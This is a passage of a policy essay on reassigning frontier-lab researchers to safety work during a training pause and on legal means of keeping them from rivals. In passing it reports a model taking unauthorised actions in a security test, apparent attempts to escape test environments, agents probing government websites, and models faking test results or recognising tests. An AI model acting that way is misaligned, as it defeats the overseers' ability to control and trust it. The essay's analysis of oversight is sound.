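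A pretraining team can usually tell fairly soon whether a change has lowered a model's error. Researchers who moved to safety would have to get used to slower feedback, since it may take months to work out whether a model that behaves well in tests is honest or has merely learned to recognise tests. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the company's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement over technical expertise in a particular field. That is encouraging for people changing fields, but someone with good judgement about making models more capable may not have it about making them safe.

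### Pause roles and the majority test

Large companies rarely change much of their staff's work within days. In the forum discussion of pauses described earlier, one participant suggested giving every employee a "pause role", or project to join if training stopped. That participant could think of only one broad example of such a fast change, the start of the Covid pandemic, when many companies would otherwise have lost much of their profit.

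The same participant warned that the work a program needs depends on why it stopped. A theft of model weights would call for security engineers, while signs of deception in a new model would call for people who understand its training. A program could assign each person a type of work in advance and choose the project later. For example, an inference engineer might always move to monitoring. Practicing for two weeks a year would take about 4% of staff time, and managers would find out who hated the work before a halt.

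In a separate forum discussion, one participant proposed a test for a company that claims to be ready to pause. It should be able to spend more than half of its computing power on safety and move more than half of its capabilities researchers to meaningful safety projects, without those researchers leaving for a capabilities start-up or continuing capabilities research short of training a frontier model. The participant added that a company nearing the point at which it would pause should put more than 10% of its effort into safety and plan for the pause every day, because jumping from 2% to 50% would waste a lot of work.

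An outside evaluator could check the headcount fairly easily but would have more trouble deciding which projects were meaningful. A company could also pass while leaving its most sought-after specialists with nothing to do.

Others in that discussion disagreed about whether a company that builds frontier models is a good place for safety research. One argued that its staff would be better placed than anyone to make progress, because they would have the right skills, a few months' more experience with the strongest models and unpublished information. Another replied that the company's culture would favor building bigger models and its business deals would depend on it, so many staff might do better safety research elsewhere. A government could arrange such a move more easily than a company could. It might lend researchers to a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute, keep paying them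 and guarantee their right to return.

### Anthropic's transfers

Anthropic came closest to a real trial in 2026. In April, it started moving about 150 product engineers to security work. After two incidents reported in late July, it paused training of its unreleased models for several weeks. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic then built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters.

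By late November the company had also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were moving from the teams that build its models, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

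At the same time, Amodei announced that Anthropic's next pretraining run would start in January at the earliest, instead of November. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic had also stopped general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse, and had limited internal use of one frontier model while it did more testing.

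Nobody seems to have publicly refused a transfer or resigned over one by 5 December. That is mildly encouraging, especially about the dozens who moved first, but the larger group had learned of its move only days before. Someone who disliked the new work would probably look for another job before saying so. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September does not count against the transfers, because he left over how AI companies were behaving, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

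The transfers were large but probably did not pass the majority test. If "dozens" means about 50, roughly 150 people had moved or were moving out of the teams that build models. That would be more than half only if those teams started with fewer than 300 people. Anthropic does not seem to have published their size, but *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had more than 5,000 employees. About 6% of the company changed jobs, counting the product engineers.

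These people also gave up less than they would in a long halt. Anthropic remained at the frontier, and its shares rose on the day of the announcement. It continued smaller-scale research and development, which Amodei expected to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thought this modeled figure was slightly too low.

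ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Amodei called six weeks "substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views could be right, because six weeks could erase a good part of a company's lead and still do little to slow the field. But it is a very short wait for a researcher deciding whether to stay.

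Pretraining may resume in January, but the dozens who moved first have no date for going back. Anthropic is therefore testing whether capabilities researchers will accept a change of career inside the company. It is not testing whether they will wait for their old work to restart or whether a team can regroup after two years apart.

Anthropic's staff may be unusually willing to move to safety research. The company had a safety team before it had a product, and its founders left OpenAI largely because they thought its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. A national program created to catch up with the American companies would probably attract more people who wanted to build a powerful model, so fewer of its staff might welcome the move.

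### OpenAI's partial pause in August

OpenAI stopped more of its work than Anthropic did, though only briefly. After the July hacking incident, whose victims included the AI model host Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored code execution in a safer form, then reviewed its other experiments one by one to decide which could resume.

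OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When it disclosed this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to gather evidence that the next model was safe to train.

So most researchers still had something to do, and much of the extra work was urgent engineering. Staff isolated experiments from the internet and from each other, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and extended monitoring to more of the training process. When the new monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the model's activity.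 Some researchers were therefore on call for safety work while keeping their usual jobs.

OpenAI also moved people. Sam Altman said the slowdown had shifted a significant number of researchers and significant computing power to alignment and monitoring, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control*. Brockman said 25% of production engineers were working to secure the company. Neither statement specifies how many capabilities researchers moved, or for how long.

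Several prominent people left OpenAI around this time, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics. But these two already worked on safety or ethics, so their departures are weak evidence of how capabilities researchers respond to reassignment. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had also been merging its safety organisation into its research organisation. That may have mattered more to them than the pause. CTech described growing frustration and burnout among staff, but attributed it to repeated management changes.

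Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Nobody can check this, but it is plausible for researchers who were alarmed by the hacking.

In late September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models again after its agents behaved in unexpected ways while searching US government websites. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. If short stops become routine, pause roles would be worth setting up because staff would use them often. Staff who have seen work resume once might also be more willing to wait the next time. Asking them to wait a year or more would still be very different.

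### Can safety teams take so many people?

Safety teams have often been small. OpenAI had only about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence in early 2024, according to Fortune (2024). If hundreds of newcomers had joined them in a month, the experienced researchers would have spent most of their time answering questions.

A simple model shows how much the initial number of safety researchers matters. Suppose a program has 1,000 researchers, and each experienced safety researcher can train two newcomers at a time. Training takes six months, after which the newcomers can train others. The table compares programs that start with 100 and 20 safety researchers.

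| Time since the halt began | Capabilities researchers placed, starting with 100 safety researchers | Capabilities researchers placed, starting with 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 200 of 900 (22%) | 40 of 980 (4%) |
| 6 months | 800 of 900 (89%) | 160 of 980 (16%) |
| 12 months | All 900 | 520 of 980 (53%) |

The larger safety team passes the majority test after six months, and the smaller one after a year. With the smaller team, 820 people would still lack a proper project at six months, and competitors would be calling them. This supports the forum proposal's preparatory stage, in which the company reaches 10% before it pauses. The numbers are guesses, and they depend on nobody leaving and on experienced researchers only teaching and supervising.

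The model is too pessimistic about engineers, many of whom need no such training. An engineer who has run a large cluster can start isolating experiments almost immediately. Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to security, and OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers there, which suggests that companies can place people fastest in security. But a program needs only a limited amount of security work, and it will need fewer people to maintain the new defences once they are in place.

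AI systems change the problem but don't remove it. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, Anthropic's interactive AI agents were working about six hours for every hour an employee worked. A newcomer could therefore run many more experiments than before, but human attention was the bottleneck. Even the company's non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. A safety team with 500 newcomers and their agents could produce an enormous number of results and have too few experienced people to notice which ones were wrong.

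A program could therefore move people into safety research in stages. Infrastructure and security staff would start first, followed by reinforcement learning researchers. Pretraining researchers would spend a few months in training, with a project already assigned. A definite start date might keep someone for that long, but the promise of a project at some point probably wouldn't.

### Does the work need models that the halt forbids?

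Some safety questions arise only in strong models. A weak model cannot hide a plan from its overseers very well, so studying one teaches researchers little about detecting hidden plans. In the forum discussion of the majority test, one participant argued that doing safety research without access to the strongest models would be like trying to improve a modern jet engine by studying only wartime propeller planes. The other side replied that methods that work only on the next model are not much use, and that a pause should give people time to find methods that would still work on far stronger ones. Small models can be good enough for some of that research.

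A program that halted training could still study, test and modify its strongest existing model. Access would be harder if that model had prompted the halt. OpenAI suspended many experiments with Astra until it could move them to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment experiments first, but some of the people who ran them presumably still had to wait.

Safety researchers should find it easier to get computing power during a halt, when they would no longer compete with the next training run. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the company never delivered that share to the intended team, which worked on controlling superhuman AI. During a halt, a company might still prefer to use its spare processors to serve customers. A state-backed program with few customers would have less reason to do so, and South Korea's planned 10,000 processors would otherwise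 stand idle.

The rules of a coordinated halt could make this worse. Lifland favours capping the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. A government that enforced a halt this way would have to decide whether safety experiments counted towards the cap. Counting them would make cheating harder but could leave hundreds of reassigned researchers with too little computing power for their work.

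### When safety research makes models more capable

Training a coding model not to fake its test results makes it both safer and more useful. The same is true of much of the alignment work on OpenAI's list, such as building better reward models and training models to be more honest about their limits. If several hundred strong researchers spent a year on problems like these, the program might end the halt with a considerably more capable model.

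How much this matters depends on the purpose of the halt. If the program stopped until it could make its models behave, better reward models are part of what it needs to restart. Brockman said that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development", so progress on them would bring the restart closer. If the program stopped to freeze capabilities while governments negotiated, the same work could undermine the agreement.

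Managers could choose projects that add little to capabilities, such as protecting model weights, monitoring, or testing for dangerous behaviour. Outside evaluators could check that the work matched its description. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. A state-backed program could invite evaluators from its rivals' governments.

But projects like these would do less to keep skills fresh. A reinforcement learning researcher would practise nearly everything a restart needs by training models to be honest, but very little of it by writing security policies. A program that wants to restart quickly will be tempted to choose safety work that closely resembles its old work, the kind that would worry its rivals most. It could compromise by allowing small, supervised training runs and reporting the results, though its pretraining engineers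 would still be short of practice.

### People who came to build

Some researchers will regard safety work as second best however good the projects are. The clearest warning comes from an unrelated change at OpenAI, which moved people and computing power from experimental projects to ChatGPT. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had spent seven years there, wanted to study how models could keep learning without forgetting what they already knew. He left in January 2026 after the company repeatedly rejected his requests for more resources, according to The American Bazaar, which was retelling a *Financial Times* report. He still had a senior job, but he lacked the means to do the research he cared about.

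Safety work at OpenAI failed to keep many of the people who chose it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit the company in April 2024, estimated that only about 16 of its roughly 30 AGI safety staff remained by that August. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team that never received its computing power, said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Those who left were still interested in safety, but at least some thought the company had lost interest.

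This suggests reassignment will work better if the program visibly gives safety its best people and resources. Anthropic moved several senior leaders to safety work, which makes it look less like a job for people the company can spare. Brockman likewise said OpenAI had put some of its best engineers on building a secure test environment early in 2026. A famous pretraining researcher might accept a large safety project with thousands of processors and the freedom to choose its methods, but not a junior role on someone else's team.

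Staff would also want to know that the work will last. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its seven-person mission alignment team and moved the members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. A researcher who spends a year learning a new field has reason to worry that the post will disappear when the program restarts. A program could promise staff a choice between returning to their old jobs and staying in safety. That would make the transfer more attractive, but managers would have to restart without anyone who stayed in safety.

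Reassignment could give researchers another reason to leave, even if they enjoy the new work. Rival laboratories also employ safety researchers and could keep recruiting them during a coordinated halt, because safety work would still be legal. After a year of monitoring work, a pretraining engineer might have two kinds of job open to them instead of one. The program would lose the engineer either way, but joining a rival's safety team should speed up the race much less than joining its training team.

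## Could a program stop its researchers from joining rivals?

Guaranteed pay and good interim work make staying more attractive. A program could also reduce the value of a rival's offer. Employers can require staff to keep secrets or to wait before joining a competitor, and governments can control who works on a technology and who may travel.

### Confidentiality and trade secrets

Companies routinely ask AI researchers to sign confidentiality agreements, and trade-secret law also protects much of the same information. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Model weights, training code and a list of failed experiments could all qualify. These protections apply in California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, and in some form in most other countries with a leading laboratory.

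Trade secret laws restrict what people may use or disclose, not where they may work. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge cannot stop someone from taking a job merely because of what they know, and can place conditions on the new job only with evidence that the person is likely to misuse a secret.

Copied files can provide evidence that a departing researcher took secrets. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, accused a former engineer, Anthony Levandowski, of downloading about 14,000 files before he left in 2016. Uber, which had bought his start-up, settled the case for shares worth about $245 million. A researcher who remembers which fix worked leaves no such record, and the new employer may never learn where the advice came from.

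### Noncompetes and paid notice

A noncompete is easier to enforce because a court only needs to know where someone works. California has refused to enforce nearly all noncompetes since 1872, with an exception for people who sell a business. Since 2024 its law has also covered those that employees signed in other states. A program in Texas might therefore keep a researcher from joining a competitor in Dallas but not one in San Francisco.

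The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all noncompetes nationwide in 2024. A federal court set the rule aside that August, holding that it was arbitrary and that the commission lacked the authority to issue it (Mondaq, *FTC walks away from rulemaking but not the fight on non-competes*). The commission accepted the ruling in September 2025 and turned to individual cases (Paul, Weiss, *FTC shifts approach to non-compete enforcement*). It removed the rule from the federal code in February 2026 (Federal Trade Commission, 2026). States still set most noncompete law, though Congress could override California's ban for a federal AI program.

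British law is more favorable to employers. Google DeepMind bars some UK staff from working for a competitor for up to 12 months after they leave, according to four former employees in a Business Insider report quoted by Slashdot. It keeps paying some of them during extended "garden leave", when they do no work. Business Today's *Amid AI race, Google paying DeepMind staff to do nothing* (2025) reports that six months is common and that senior researchers have faced a year. One former employee asked who would hire someone unable to start for a year and said, "That's forever in AI." Google defended the terms as standard, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025).

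Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind executive who had moved to Microsoft, wrote in March 2025 that DeepMind staff contacted him every week asking how to escape these terms. His first advice was not to sign, according to ITC.ua's *Google pays salaries to AI engineers for a year after dismissal* (2025). People who have already signed can wait, negotiate, or move somewhere that won't enforce the clause.

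A rival can also pay the employer to release its researchers. In May 2026 DeepMind agreed to pay roughly $100 million to hire more than 20 researchers from the start-up Contextual AI and license its technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026). That is nearly $5 million a person, though the price included the technology. A halted start-up running out of money might find such an offer hard to refuse. Its noncompetes would not prevent the deal, since only the start-up could enforce them.

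Britain may restrict noncompetes. In 2023 the government planned to cap them at three months, but it never changed the law, according to Lewis Silkin's *Options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). A later government suggested banning them either for everyone or only for people below a salary threshold, perhaps £125,140 a year, according to Global Workplace Insider's *Government consults on major reform of non-compete clauses* (2025). The UK competition authority, the CMA, preferred a threshold, with a time limit on noncompetes for people who earn more. Most frontier researchers presumably earn more than the threshold, so under that plan they could still face a time-limited noncompete.

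A six-month limit on noncompetes would change little for most British employers, because six months is already the most common length, according to Mondaq's *UK reviews reform for non-compete clauses*. The limit would halve DeepMind's longest noncompetes. If the government banned noncompetes altogether, employers might instead withdraw deferred pay from people who join competitors. A rich rival could reimburse those people for the lost pay, as it could for a lost retention bonus.

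The noncompete rules for the planned European laboratory would depend on where it employs people. In Germany, for example, an employer must pay a former employee at least half of their previous earnings during a noncompete, which can last up to two years.

### Agreements not to hire

Laboratories could also promise not to recruit from a program that has stopped. In the 2000s Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe and other technology companies agreed not to approach some of each other's employees. The US Justice Department sued six companies in 2010, and they settled by promising to stop. About 64,000 employees then brought a class action for lost wages, and in 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled it for $415 million.

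These agreements also had gaps, since Facebook refused Google's request to join and kept hiring Google's engineers. A laboratory that refused to join an AI agreement could likewise keep hiring from the others, and would face less competition for the people it wanted.

Antitrust law might also obstruct the pause itself. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed that all frontier developers stop certain work whenever one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. A contract between the companies to do this might break US or European antitrust law, so the paper suggests that each company could instead sign separately with a shared auditor or an industry body. Alaga and Schuett expected this to avoid the problem but cautioned that they were not antitrust experts.

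The same device might not protect a promise not to hire. Courts can treat separate contracts with a middleman as one conspiracy if the competitors understand they are all making the same promise. A halt on training also has a safety purpose that a company could explain to a judge, whereas a hiring ban mainly restrains employees who have done nothing wrong.

Alaga and Schuett note that governments have granted antitrust exemptions to other industries on matters of public importance. In 2004 Congress created one for hiring, which protected the system that matches new American doctors with hospitals but did not let the hospitals agree on pay. In 2020 the US government approved an agreement that gave companies a defence against antitrust claims when they coordinated supplies for the Covid pandemic.

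Congress could probably exempt a government-approved pause and include a limited hiring rule. The case for such a rule would be strongest if it lasted only as long as the halt, let people change jobs within safety research and compensated those it affected. But an exemption would only permit the agreement, and rivals would have little reason to sign if one program stopped alone.

### Clearances, secrecy and export controls

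Security clearances let a government decide who learns a secret. Cleared staff promise to protect what they learn even after they leave, and US rules generally require them to report foreign travel. But they could still resign from a halted program and work for another laboratory, as long as they kept the secrets. Since 2022, US law has also barred some former intelligence staff from working for foreign governments for a time. A similar law for AI researchers would amount to a noncompete enforced by the state.

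Secrecy law can cover people who never had a clearance. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private company produced it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites this "born secret" doctrine as a precedent for restricting AI research. Courts have never settled whether the doctrine is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

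The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets US agencies forbid patent applicants to disclose or use an invention. An AI secrecy law would be harder to enforce than the nuclear secrecy law was in 1946, because thousands of people in private companies already know how to train frontier models.

Export controls can apply to conversations as well as goods. Under the American "deemed export" rule, an employer may need a licence before sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee, even in its own office. The rule exempts permanent residents and published information. In the 1990s, supporters of the encryption program PGP used the exemption for publications to get around a similar control. They printed its source code in books, exported them legally, and had volunteers in Europe scan the pages.

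The US government has also controlled what its citizens do abroad. In October 2022 it began requiring Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. ASML, the Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. A similar rule could make it illegal for an American AI researcher to join a laboratory in Beijing, but it would not apply to a Chinese citizen who had worked in the United States and then gone home.

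Visas are a clumsy way to keep foreign researchers from joining rivals. A visa tied to one employer makes it harder to move to a domestic rival, but a researcher who resigns and cannot find a new sponsor may have to leave the country, and the government has less power over what researchers do abroad. Other governments can use visas to recruit them. In 1992 the US Congress offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons or other high technology.

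### China's travel restrictions

China has imposed the best-documented travel limits on AI researchers. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that government agencies had begun requiring some people doing advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. The limits began early that year, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Before then, such limits applied mostly to executives of state-owned companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics.

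By September the authorities had extended the requirement to the families of some AI and semiconductor executives. In *怕都跑去美國？*, written for the Taiwanese site Newtalk, 黃 (2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that some spouses and children needed approval even for short trips. This was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether the requirement covered every restricted person's family. Both of Bloomberg's accounts relied on anonymous sources, and there seems to be no public count of those affected.

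Since 15 September 2026, China has been able to stop citizens from leaving the country if they break technology trade rules and endanger its industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Someone who commits a crime abroad that endangers national security can lose the right to leave again for six months to three years after returning. China's internet regulator said the measures targeted illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers.

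One reason for the limits seems to be the sale of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots that was based in Singapore. Meta bought it for $2 billion, and the Chinese government later made Meta undo the deal, according to InternetUA. Refusing a founder permission to travel is much easier than reversing a sale.

Travel limits probably keep some senior people in the country, at least for a while. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* warned that they could also have the opposite effect. InternetUA noted that ambitious researchers might leave early in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to restrict. A program that relied on such limits could lose many of the researchers who would have succeeded its current experts.

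Democracies would find it harder to impose such limits. International human rights law protects the right to leave one's country, but allows exceptions for national security. Courts would probably want the government to justify restricting each person, and the seven countries behind the European laboratory would have to agree on whom to restrict.

### Research bans in a draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty would ban the work itself instead of restricting who may do it and where. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits large training runs and prohibits research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence. The ban would cover research into better methods for training general-purpose models, more efficient AI chips, and techniques that make violations harder to detect, such as training across many small sites. Medical and other specialised AI research could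 continue.

Countries would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. The ban would apply even if a company in one country hired someone in a second to operate computers in a third, so a researcher could not avoid it by moving between member countries.

In their draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that limiting computing power would not be enough. They use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model with the same capability would need less than half a percent of the original computation after five years, and governments might have to monitor ordinary computers. They consider research restrictions undesirable but necessary.

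The draft proposes monitoring researchers to check compliance. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research and track where they now work. They could also place auditors in high-risk organisations. Each country would set penalties strong enough to deter violations.

The number of people involved depends on whom officials watch. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Suppose each person is interviewed twice a year, and each interview takes one official a day, so that an official can do 200 a year. Interviewing the 5,000 would take 50 officials, and the 70,000 would take 700. A large government could afford either, though many of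 the 70,000 would have no connection to frontier AI.

An interviewer could still miss a lot. The draft acknowledges that a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. It was also written in 2025, when AI models did not seem able to advance the field much on their own. By late 2026 they were doing a growing share of AI research, so employment records would be weaker evidence of what a laboratory was working on.

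Research bans would also put people out of work. The draft's commentary cites the Moscow centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists as evidence that incentives can complement penalties. But the proposed articles on research don't require any country to provide such support, which looks like a serious omission. Someone who has lost a career and faces regular interviews has little reason to cooperate with inspectors, and would be an obvious recruit for a secret project.

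### Costs to liberty, recruitment and whistleblowing

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse powers to track researchers, but they argue that unrestrained development carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest safeguards such as multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency. Their comparison is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doubts that would be accepting a certain loss of liberty to guard against a speculative danger. The argument is also weaker for a unilateral halt, since rivals could keep building the technology.

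Restrictions can also reduce recruitment years before any halt. According to the Zeki Data analysis reported by Nolan, DeepMind made almost half of the research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but less than a fifth three years later. Its noncompetes may have put people off, but its move towards products and the arrival of well-funded competitors may also have contributed. A new national laboratory would risk losing more recruits, because it would lack DeepMind's reputation to compensate for the restrictions.

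The threat to whistleblowing is easier to document. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the terms after the reports. A halted program would have stronger reasons to demand silence, and a secrecy law could make breaking such a promise a crime. Yet the program's staff would be among the few people able to report that it had secretly resumed training.

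The MIRI draft tries to protect whistleblowers. It would void any contract term that prevented someone from reporting a violation, and it would require countries to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. It lists cancelling a visa and restricting a person's movement as retaliation. These protections would be hard to reconcile with exit permits like China's. A researcher whose spouse and children need official permission to travel has good reason to keep quiet, even with treaty protections.

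### Holding people or delaying them

A waiting period before joining a rival can lead some researchers to stay. In the earlier invented example, a researcher with an outside offer of $1 million over two years stays if the chance of a restart is above 50%. If the researcher must first wait six months on the old salary, leaving brings in $900,000 over the two years, and the threshold falls to 25%. With a twelve-month wait, leaving brings in $800,000, so any chance of a restart is enough. But a rival could cancel the effect of the twelve-month wait with a $200,000 signing bonus.

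Suppose the restriction changed nobody's mind. The table uses the earlier guesses for a program of 1,000 researchers that stops alone: 4% of the remaining staff leave each month, and 60% of those who leave go to active rivals.

| Wait before joining a rival | Recruits working for rivals after 12 months | After 24 months | Researcher-years rivals gain in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 232 | 375 | 435 |
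| 6 months | 130 | 312 | 263 |
| 12 months | 0 | 232 | 126 |

The program loses the same number of people in every row, but a one-year wait reduces the work rivals get from them by about 70%. Paying the 232 people rivals recruit in the first year $300,000 each to wait would cost about $70 million, far less than the $425 million in bonuses in the earlier example. If training restarted during the wait, the program could also try to hire them back.

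The delay also makes their knowledge less useful. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A researcher who arrived after a year would therefore bring few technical secrets that a strong rival still needed. Experience of running large projects would stay useful for longer. In a halt of several years, most researchers who left would still reach a rival before the halt ended.

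A waiting period could even make people resign sooner. If the one-year wait starts when someone leaves, a researcher who expects a long halt has a reason to resign on the first day so that the wait ends sooner, particularly if it is paid. The program could remove that incentive by counting months spent on safety research towards the year. Researchers' knowledge of capabilities would become outdated as quickly as if they had left, and the program would have their help in the meantime.
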